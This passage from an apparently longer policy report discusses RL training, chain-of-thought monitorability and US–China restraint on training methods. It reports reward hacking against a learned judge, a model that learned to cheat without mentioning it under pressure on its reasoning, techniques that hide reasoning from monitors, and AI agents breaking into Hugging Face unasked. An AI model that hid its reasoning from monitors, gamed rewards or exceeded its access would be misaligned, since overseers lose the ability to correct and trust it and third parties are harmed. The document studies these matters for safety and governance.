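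These precautions did not prevent reward hacking when DeepSeek trained a model against this judge for roughly 700 steps. The model's programming pass rate fell modestly, within the 28% to 36% range shown on DeepSeek's graph. But the drop led DeepSeek to use preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage.

Fixed rules largely avoid this problem, but there is no answer key for honesty or good judgement. To train those qualities, a lab has to go back to human examples or a learned judge.

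### R1-Zero's mixed languages

R1-Zero is a useful test because DeepSeek gave it no examples of reasoning after pretraining and rewarded only its answers and their format. OpenAI's reasoning models may have similar origins. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) a mid-2023 project that made the company's researchers confident they could scale up training in which pretrained models form their own chains of thought.

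R1-Zero's reasoning became hard to read, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a chain of thought. DeepSeek thinks it probably mixed the two because V3-Base had learned mostly from English and Chinese text. The model didn't invent a private language. RL can reinforce only what a model writes, and a pretrained model rarely writes anything far from human text. The mixing would have been less of an obstacle for a bilingual reader, though DeepSeek lists poor readability as a separate problem.

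For R1, DeepSeek added a language consistency reward,

$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}},$$

directly to the rest of the reward. If a correct answer earns one point, a correct answer with half its reasoning in the wrong language gets 1.5 and a correct one entirely in the right language gets 2.

The effect can be stronger than this difference suggests, because GRPO compares each answer's reward with the mean for the same question and divides the difference by the standard deviation. Suppose all 16 answers are wrong, with eight entirely in English and eight 90% in English. Without the language reward, the model learns nothing from them. With it, the mean reward is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the consistent answers get an advantage of +1 and the mixed ones get −1, and the model can learn to stay in one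 language even from problems it can't solve.

DeepSeek tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned from examples like R1's and also began to mix languages during RL. It trained the model for about 5,000 steps twice, once with the reward and once without it, and published the results as graphs rather than exact figures.

| Measure | Range covered by the graph | Effect of the language reward |
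|---|---|---|
| Words in the target language | 86 to 100% | Stayed stable instead of gradually falling |
| AIME, mathematics | 45 to 62.5% | About the same score |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 38 to 50% | Slightly lower score |

Making the reasoning readable therefore reduced performance only a little in this experiment. But the model was far smaller than R1-Zero and had already learned from readable examples, so it had less to correct. The reward also measures only which language the words are in, so a chain of thought can be entirely in English and still leave out the step that matters. DeepSeek still found the model's output sometimes chaotic after using this reward in R1's first round of RL. When it collected examples for the next stage, it threw out chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

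### Should labs reward readable reasoning?

DeepSeek's fix conflicts with a precaution that other researchers consider important. If a lab scores what a model writes in its chain of thought, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. OpenAI therefore aims not to grade chains of thought during RL. In a small Google training run, pressure on the reasoning text made the model more likely to cheat without mentioning it, according to a safety document quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

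Counting English words is a mild form of grading, because it affects the form of the reasoning more than the content. R1's safety judge went further by scoring the whole response, including the chain of thought. DeepSeek trained this judge on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness judge scored only the final summary, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere less with the reasoning. Penalising a harmful plan in the chain of thought may remove the plan from the text without changing the model's behaviour.

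The precaution is also easy to break by mistake. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training several models, including GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear evidence that this reduced people's ability to monitor those models, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough training pressure on chains of thought would make models harder to monitor.

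Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a reward that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the reasoning. It uses the mutual information between the chain of thought $C$ and the output $Y$,

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C),$$

where $H$ is uncertainty. The value is high when reading the chain of thought makes the output much easier to predict. The researchers tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor for different reasons: compression of the text, training against a monitor, and fine-tuning on artificial documents. Monitoring improved in all three cases. The method rewards reasoning that predicts what the model does, which is closer to what a safety team needs than the right language. It still doesn't guarantee that the text gives the true reasons.

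### Is RL the main threat?

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that RL harms monitorability less than R1-Zero's reasoning might suggest. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, found no meaningful loss of monitorability from RL at the largest scale then in use, and longer chains of thought were easier to follow. The scale of RL has grown since then, so the result may not hold for the newest models.

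OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, examined pretraining, model design, RL and training on model-generated data. It used two indirect measures. One was how well a model can reason without writing anything down, since a model that does this well may leave less for a monitor to read. The other was how well a model can control what it writes in its chain of thought, since a model with that control could write something misleading.

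The ability to reason without text closely tracked improvements in pretraining, which the researchers measured by perplexity. If $L$ is the pretraining loss over $T$ tokens, then

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L/T}.$$

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Lower perplexity is better. draganover (2026) compiles further evidence of the same relationship in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*.

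A plausible explanation is that human text skips steps. If a page gives a problem and then the answer, a model can predict the answer only by doing the missing work internally. Worked solutions that leave out checking and backtracking may have the same effect.

Imitating human text teaches a model to write readable language, but a model that imitates better also has less need to write out its reasoning. RL taught R1-Zero to write more. A lab that cut back on RL and used the chips for pretraining could therefore end up with a model that shows less of its reasoning, which weakens the case that imitation is the safer kind of training.

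RL also carries risks. OpenAI found that both RL and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The finding about model-generated data matters for distillation, a form of imitation that Chinese labs use heavily. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

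Some designs increase the amount of reasoning a model does without writing it out. A looped model passes each token through the same layers several times, instead of once, before writing anything, so it can do more calculation with the same number of parameters. Looping saves memory but not arithmetic, because each pass takes as many operations as the first.

In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used this technique in Astra. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the alarm that followed. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Pachocki didn't deny that Astra used looping, but replied that its depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth here means the amount of calculation a model can do in sequence before writing a token.

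The reply is partly persuasive. V3 has 61 layers, so by writing 1,000 tokens it can carry a calculation through 61,000 layers in sequence. Even with twice the depth, 122 layers, it would still need to write out any long calculation. But some of Astra's critics object more to the precedent than to the size of the change. They want a norm that no company gives up readable reasoning for better performance, and a small first step makes that norm harder to defend.

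The length of a model's written reasoning is not a reliable sign of whether looping has made the model harder to monitor. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared two looped models with four and eight passes on eight tasks. On most tasks, the models wrote about the same amount of text either way, and changes in length did not correlate significantly with changes in monitorability.

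A chip shortage could increase or reduce how much of a model's reasoning people can read. A lab with fewer chips can do less pretraining, so its base model has higher perplexity and probably has to write down more of its reasoning. But every token the model writes takes chip time, so the lab also has more reason to compress chains of thought or adopt a looped design that fits into less memory.

### What restraint could mean

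Restraint here means a decision not to use a training method that would make models more capable or cheaper. Whether rival states would accept such limits is a separate matter, but they would first need to know what they were agreeing to. The evidence on readable reasoning suggests four possible limits:

- Keeping reasoning readable. A lab would not train a model to compress its chain of thought or reward it for the opinions expressed there, and it would test every new model for lost readability. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends standard published tests of clarity, coherence and faithfulness. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes one indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring needs, so that outsiders can look for the earliest one to fail. In Europe, developers could report such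 results to the EU's AI Office under its code of practice, according to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.
- Limiting the share of outcome-based RL. A lab would cap the part of its training compute that goes to RL with rewards for final results. The cap would have to be very low to rule out a run like R1-Zero's, which took less than 4% as many chip-hours as V3's pretraining. It would also have to count the RL behind any model whose outputs the lab copies, or distillation would provide a way around it.
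- Forgoing designs that reason without text. A lab would limit how many layers a model can use in sequence before it writes a token, counting repeated passes through the same layer. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 could serve as a starting point for the limit.
- Capping how well the base model predicts text. OpenAI has proposed a limit on perplexity as a way to slow AI progress in general, and it would also slow the growth of silent reasoning. It would leave labs free to improve their models through RL. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that downloadable reasoning models with equally good base models have still improved about half as fast as the best downloadable models overall.

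## Does rivalry between the United States and China make restraint about training methods unlikely?

The pessimistic view is that neither country will give up a useful training method, however risky, because the other would use it and get ahead. The argument has four premises:

1. The riskier method gives the state that uses it an advantage.
2. Each state values that advantage more than its own share of the added risk.
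3. Neither state can confirm that the other is abstaining.
4. A state that is short of chips gains most from a cheaper method, so China has an extra reason to use it.

The conclusion depends most on the second premise, as a simple game shows.

### A game for two states

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to use a risky method. If only one uses it, that state gains an advantage $a$ and the other loses the same amount. If either uses it, both suffer a harm $C$, for example from an AI system that attacks computers everywhere. If both use it, their advantages cancel out and each suffers a further harm $d$. Each state therefore scores 0 if both abstain and $-C-d$ if both use the method. If only one uses it, that state scores $a-C$ and the other scores $-a-C$.

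With $a=3$ and $d=1$, the scores are:

| Choices | If $C=2$ | If $C=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both abstain | 0 each | 0 each |
| One uses the method | User 1, rival −5 | User −2, rival −8 |
| Both use the method | −3 each | −6 each |

When $C=2$, each state scores higher by using the method, whatever the other does. If China abstains, the United States scores 1 by using it and 0 by abstaining. If China uses it, the United States scores −3 by using it and −5 by abstaining. China faces the same choice, so both use the method and score −3, although each would score 0 if both abstained. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promising to abstain doesn't help because each state would gain by breaking the promise.

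When $C=5$, each state prefers to abstain if the other does, since it would lose 2 by using the method alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Nobody has to enforce restraint once both states expect it. But if each expects the other to use the method, both will use it, because abstaining alone is the worst outcome.

In general, a state prefers to use the method against an abstaining rival when $a>C$, and against a rival that uses it when $a>d$. In a stag hunt, the choice also depends on trust. A state should abstain if it thinks the probability that its rival will abstain is above

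$$q^* = \frac{a-d}{C-d}.$$

With $C=5$, that is 50%. With $C=9$, it falls to 25%.

Neither state knows $C$, so each must act on its best estimate. Suppose a state thinks $C$ is equally likely to be 2 or 5. The average is 3.5, so it should abstain only if it is at least 80% sure that its rival will. If it thinks the chance of 5 is less than one in three, the average falls below 3 and it should use the method even if it is certain that its rival will abstain. Evidence that a method is dangerous therefore makes restraint more attractive and lowers how sure a state must be that its rival will abstain.

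But both states have to believe the evidence. If the United States thinks $C$ is 5 and China thinks it is 2, China will use the method, and the United States then does better by using it too.

### Does the riskier method give an advantage?

Giving up some training methods would clearly make a model less capable. A lab that gave up RL on final answers, for example, would lose most of what made R1-Zero good at mathematics. Keeping a model's reasoning readable may reduce performance much less, as DeepSeek's test of its reward for consistent language suggests.

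An advantage may not last long either. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that giving up safety permanently for a lead that disappears in months makes no sense. But a state that holds back also has only a few months before its rival catches up or pulls ahead.

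A brief lead would matter much more if it came at a decisive moment. Rhodium Group considers whether such a moment will come to be the fundamental question behind the dispute over controls. If AI systems become able to build their own successors without human help, the first country to develop such systems might gain a lead that nobody can close, or the effects might appear gradually. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) doubts that a slightly better model would bring military domination, since manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

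Risky methods can also set back the labs that use them. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If a method makes such setbacks more common, a lab has a selfish reason to avoid it.

Restraint may even attract staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies became much more interested in the practice after a few of these recruits told them it was why they had joined. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's example also encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence. The pressure to copy such practices is probably weaker between the two countries, because American and Chinese labs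 compete less for the same staff and customers.

### Do states value the advantage more than the risk?

American politicians have often talked as if rivalry with China makes restraint unlikely. In 2025, Congress considered banning states from regulating AI for ten years, and according to Abiri, supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The House passed the ban, but it did not become law. The same year, OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

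Abiri thinks this view is mistaken even on national security grounds, because dangerous abilities spread to rivals and criminals, and a country without safeguards is more exposed to them. Abiri also argues that good regulation can speed up innovation, but much of the research behind that claim concerns environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to limits on training methods.

Estimates of the danger can change quickly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing AI development made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. He changed his mind partly because of how much AI had begun to speed up AI research, and partly because a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026 without being asked to. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12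 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would hurt China too, so it counts toward $C$ in the game.

The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX endorsed the essay, according to *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Chinese commentators were much less receptive. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. A competitor's warning is weak evidence for Beijing, especially when it comes with a request for tighter export controls. Test results from Chinese labs or government testers would probably do more to raise Beijing's estimate of $C$.

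The premise also treats each country as a single decision-maker, but individual labs choose their training methods. A lab gets most of the revenue from a risky method, while other people suffer most of the harm. Parrack writes that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents. A lab may therefore use a method that its own country would be better off without. Domestic regulation could prevent this without an agreement between the two governments.

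### Can either state confirm that the other abstains?

Inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can observe training methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor or restrict AI hardware. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use a lot of power and give off heat. Software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, at least when nobody is trying to fool it. But knowing that a data centre is training a model doesn't reveal whether the model is learning by imitation or by RL. Much of the work in RL is generating text, which looks a lot like serving customers. R1-Zero's run needed only 512 chips for about eight days, and more efficient methods make a forbidden run even easier to hide. Ansari finds that the tools a treaty needs most, such as meters inside chips and cryptographic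 proof of how a lab trained a model, are also the least developed. Chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to become widespread. Limits on a model's design or on how readable its reasoning is are easier to check if the lab releases the model for download, because outsiders can then examine it. In his September essay, Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each lab, with access much like an employee's, and examine its training processes. This could reveal the method directly, but Beijing and Washington would each have to accept evaluators whom the other trusted.

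Even without reliable verification, a state can try to earn its rival's trust by abstaining first. In the stag hunt, if the United States visibly abstains, China scores 0 by abstaining and −2 by using the method, so it should abstain too. In the prisoner's dilemma, China would use the method and score 1.

This helps explain a disagreement among people who all want to slow down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. In his November essay, Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. A week later, Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that Amodei would support one if it were verifiable and included China. A player in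 a stag hunt would make the same choice if it did not trust its rival enough to go first.

### Does a shortage of chips make restraint harder?

The fourth premise is mostly wrong about RL, because a general shortage of chips favours imitation. A ban on large-scale RL might therefore set American labs back more than Chinese ones.

The premise is more plausible for looped designs and compressed chains of thought. These methods could make a model harder to monitor, but they are more useful to a lab that can't buy more chips.

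If one state has much more to gain, its choice can lead both to abandon restraint. Suppose the harm is $C=5$ and the American advantage is still 3, but a chip shortage raises the Chinese advantage to 6. China now scores $6-5=1$ by using the method alone, so it will do so even if it trusts the United States completely. The United States will then use the method too.

### What a model of AI races adds

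In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race between $n$ teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c-s$ wins, so taking precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability $s$ and causes a disaster otherwise.

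A team scores 1 if it builds a safe AI, $1-e$ if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where $e$ measures the enmity between teams. At $e=0$ a team doesn't mind which team builds the safe AI, and at $e=1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the size of the lead determines the leader's safety. Let the leader be ahead by $\Delta$ and choose safety $s$. The second team can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to just under $s-\Delta$, which gives it an expected score of about $s-\Delta$. If it lets the leader win, it can expect $s(1-e)$. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as

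$$s-\Delta \le s(1-e), \quad\text{or}\quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of $\Delta/e$, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead ($\Delta$) of 0.2 and an enmity ($e$) of 0.5, the safety level is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity raises safety to 0.8.

The formulas give the following chances of disaster, depending on what the teams know:

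| Teams | Enmity $e$ | Range of capability $\mu$ | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and $\mu$ is large. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

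The race is safer when there is less enmity and when $\mu$ is larger, meaning that skill matters more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues suggest directing research towards approaches where taking risks brings little reward. For training methods, this could mean finding ways to keep reasoning readable with almost no loss of performance.

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a close rival has less room for caution. But in the stag hunt, restraint is easier when each side knows the other is abstaining. An agreement would therefore work best if inspectors could confirm which methods a lab uses without revealing how capable its models are. Evaluators inside a lab could find that difficult, since they would see both the methods and the capabilities.

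The race model has only one winner, and only the winner's precautions matter. In reality, the United States and China each release many models, and an unsafe model from the country that is behind can also do damage. A race with many rounds gives restraint a better chance, because each state can respond to what the other did before. Suppose the two states play the prisoner's dilemma above repeatedly, and each abstains until the other uses the method. Cheating brings a gain of 1 in the first round and a loss of 3 in every later one. If $\delta$ is the weight a state gives to the next round compared with the current one, cheating doesn't pay when

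$$\delta > \frac{a-C}{a+d} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

If cheating takes three rounds to discover, $\delta$ has to be above 0.63. If winning one round decides the whole contest, the threat of retaliation doesn't deter cheating. Whether an early lead would be decisive therefore matters for restraint as well as for the size of the advantage.

### Does a wide lead make slowing down affordable?

Supporters of export controls have argued that the controls make restraint possible. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei accepted that China would jump ahead if the United States just slowed down. He proposed using export controls to build a lead. If the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead on safety, though he admitted that this might not work. The November essay still combines the two goals, calling for the United States to seek coordination with China on safety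 while "holding the line on export controls".

Hal Brands makes a similar argument in the American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), on the condition that the United States ensures China holds back too. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. These arguments are mostly about slowing AI development in general, but they apply equally to giving up a particular training method.

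The current lead is much shorter than the one in Amodei's example. A quarter of a seven-month lead is less than two months. Amodei's November essay proposes that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project estimates this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The current lead could just about cover that delay. But Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, longer than any likely American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary.

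Parrack argues that months are the wrong measure of the American lead. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack thinks the lab's advantage makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast, because doubling the number of chips less than doubles the speed of research. American labs could therefore keep pace with China using only part of their computing power, and devote the rest to safety and security.

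If China put half its computing power into research, a single American lab could match that with a small part of its own. By Parrack's figures, the United States would then have roughly 8.5 times China's total computing power left for running AI systems, while China would have half its total left, a ratio of about 17 to 1.

But China could combine its chips in a single project while American companies kept theirs separate. If four American labs shared the national total equally, each would have only 2.25 times what China's project had. Stolen models would also shrink the lead. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" while China can steal or copy the results of American research, and argues that slowing down would give labs time to improve their security. Slowing down may also delay Chinese labs somewhat, since they learn partly from American models.

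The larger problem is competition among American labs. In the race model, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second-placed team, and a leading American lab's closest rival is often another American lab. Export controls don't widen the gap between them. In his September plan, Amodei therefore also asks companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which would need government support. Without such limits, labs may use a national lead to go faster. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, values computing power because it lets labs train larger models and run more experiments.

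### Do controls make an agreement harder?

Chinese reactions to Amodei's September essay support the claim that controls harden the rivalry. In the essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to restrict smuggling and remote access. He expected these measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony", Stan reports, and Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". The technology commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei wanted China to cooperate while he tried to slow it down.

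These statements serve Beijing's interests, since it wants the controls lifted whatever it thinks about AI safety. But the difficulty Xiang raises is real. Salib (2026) and Simon Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten to restrict trade unless China agrees to mutual limits. Their plan uses controls to get a deal, while Amodei's uses them to secure a lead with or without a deal.

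In the race model, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 give the leader a safety level of 0.4. If controls double the lead and leave enmity unchanged, safety rises to 0.8. If they also double enmity, safety falls back to 0.4. So in this model, controls improve safety only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. Nobody has measured enmity in a way that would allow this comparison.

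The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that general worries about AI misuse turned into worries about China. American policy then supported companies trying to be the first to build general AI and tried to slow China down. If Chinese officials see a safety proposal as part of that policy, they have reason to discount its warnings, and their estimate of $C$ stays low.

The critics also argue that the United States can offer China chips in exchange for restraint, or threaten to cut off supplies, only while China needs American chips. Rhodium Group describes Jensen Huang, now Nvidia's former chief executive, and other opponents of tighter controls as betting that China's dependence will give the United States strategic leverage.

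But loose controls may not preserve that dependence. Beijing's ban on H20 imports shows that it is willing to give up American chips to help its own industry. Even if chip sales keep China dependent, they do nothing for restraint unless Washington eventually uses its leverage to ask for something in return.

### What evidence would settle the dispute?

The claim that a wide lead lets American labs show restraint without falling behind implies that they will take more precautions as their lead grows. If strict enforcement widened the gap in computing power, as Rhodium Group expects, and American labs then gave up risky methods or spent a larger share of their chips on safety, that would support the claim. If they trained larger models at full speed, the lead would have allowed restraint without causing it. Researchers would also have to check whether new laws or another serious incident explained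 the change.

If controls harden the rivalry, Beijing should become less willing to discuss limits after new restrictions and more willing after old ones are relaxed. The rules became looser in January 2026 and much tighter in November, but a before-and-after comparison would be weak evidence by itself because tariffs, elections and AI incidents also affected relations that year. Private exchanges between officials or safety researchers would be more informative than newspaper editorials, which are partly meant to influence Washington.

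Chinese companies' chip purchases would show whether export controls cause self-reliance. If the companies could buy American chips freely and Beijing still told them not to, the controls could not be the main cause. If they returned to Nvidia in large numbers and Huawei's orders fell, Huang's argument that the controls cause self-reliance would be stronger. Beijing's ban on the H20 suggests that the controls are not the main cause, but the H20 was a deliberately weakened chip, so the H200 would be a better test.

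For training methods, researchers could compare the model designs of Chinese labs with different supplies of chips. If the labs with the fewest chips were the first to adopt looped layers or compressed reasoning, export controls would be adding to the risk they are meant to give the United States time to manage. Many Chinese labs publish their designs and model weights, so outsiders could do this without Beijing's permission.

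The most direct test of the bargaining argument would be an American offer to license a fixed number of chips in return for a limit that outsiders can check, such as a requirement that every released model have readable reasoning. If Beijing accepted and kept to the limit, access to chips would have led to some restraint. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because Beijing might object to the limit itself or doubt that the next US administration would keep licensing the chips.

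## What restraint have the two governments and their labs shown so far?

Past conduct gives some evidence of whether a state would give up a useful training method, a question game theory can't settle. Most arms agreements limit how much of something a state may own, whereas a limit on training would prohibit a method. The closest precedents are three cases from biology: the pause on recombinant DNA research, the ban on biological weapons, and the limits on editing genes that children inherit. These cases give some idea of when such limits hold, but they are too few and too selectively chosen to show how often states accept them.

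### Three limits on methods in biology

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy the result. Some of them feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape from a lab and spread among people. In July 1974, a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance they didn't already have, or that copied the DNA of animal viruses in bacteria. As far as anyone knows, academic researchers complied.

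About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with a scale of precautions. Riskier experiments needed better-sealed labs and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. The group agreed to put off a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

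The technique was valuable, and by 1978 the company Genentech had used it to make human insulin in bacteria. The limits held anyway, partly because they cost biologists some time and convenience but let most of the research go on. Breaches were also fairly easy to notice, since biologists publish their methods and work alongside colleagues who may object. In 1977, a San Francisco team racing to copy the rat insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the copies and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the journal *Science* exposed the breach later that year. The NIH began to relax its rules at the end of 1978, as the dangers began to look smaller than Berg's committee had feared.

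The Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month after the Asilomar meeting and was much less effective. President Richard Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for a treaty. The United States gave up little by doing so. Germs act slowly, depend on the wind and can infect the attacker's own troops, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. Cheap biological weapons would also have helped poorer states more than the United States.

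The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly broke it from the start. It set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes disguised as civilian drug research centres, and used genetic engineering to make germs that antibiotics couldn't kill. Berg's committee had asked researchers to put off several kinds of work, including this one. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

The treaty doesn't provide for inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Ten years later a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, provided much better evidence, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in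 1992.

American restraint survived all this, but going first did not persuade the Soviet Union to follow. Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet weapons scientist who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement. This is how a stag hunt fails, because a state that doesn't trust its rival's restraint sees no reason for its own. A vaccine factory looks much like a weapons factory, just as a data centre running RL looks much like one serving customers. A forbidden training run could also be far smaller than the Soviet programme. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft agreement to add inspections to the treaty, arguing that they would miss cheats while exposing its own defence and trade secrets. Labs could make the same objection to inspections of their training.

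China's limits on human gene editing are the best evidence that Beijing will forbid a technique at home without getting anything in return. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a university researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. A third child was born later. China had ruled out such pregnancies since 2003, but only in ministry guidelines with weak penalties. In December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. The legislature then made implanting an edited human embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison, effective March 2021. In 2024, the science ministry published ethical guidelines that rule out any clinical use of edited eggs, sperm or embryos but still allow laboratory research.

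Countries also give up little wealth or power by banning embryo editing, because doctors can already keep a father from passing on HIV, and screening embryos avoids many inherited diseases. Violations are likely to come out eventually, since a child is lasting evidence and scientists usually want credit. He Jiankui hid his work from the authorities, but a reporter found it through entries in a clinical trials register. This restraint will face a harder test if editing becomes safe enough to sell. By late 2025, the American start-up Preventive had raised about $30 million for research on editing embryos.

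### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments' talks about AI have barely started compared with any of these cases. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) notes that their last official dialogue on AI was in May 2024, two years before Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start another. The new dialogue's first session took place in September, as part of a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

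Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments published nearly identical texts on AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. They said they would hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November ("by November" in the American text), and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

The White House and Chinese accounts differ on one point, which is a reason to read such summaries with caution. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout and has no such item, although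 it includes the loan of two giant pandas.

The incident channel could matter because a malfunctioning AI system may look like a deliberate attack. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about problems with its own models. But Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. Two days before the leaders met again in November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

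A working channel might also help indirectly with training methods. If Beijing had to report a serious failure of a Chinese model, or received detailed reports of American failures, it would have better evidence of how dangerous certain methods are than a competitor's warning. But the reports would need to include how the lab had trained the model, and neither government has promised that.

It is less clear what the two leaders agreed at the November meeting, held in Shenzhen on the 19th. Trump told NBC afterwards that they both thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI, but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed humans should be involved in military decisions (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed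 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

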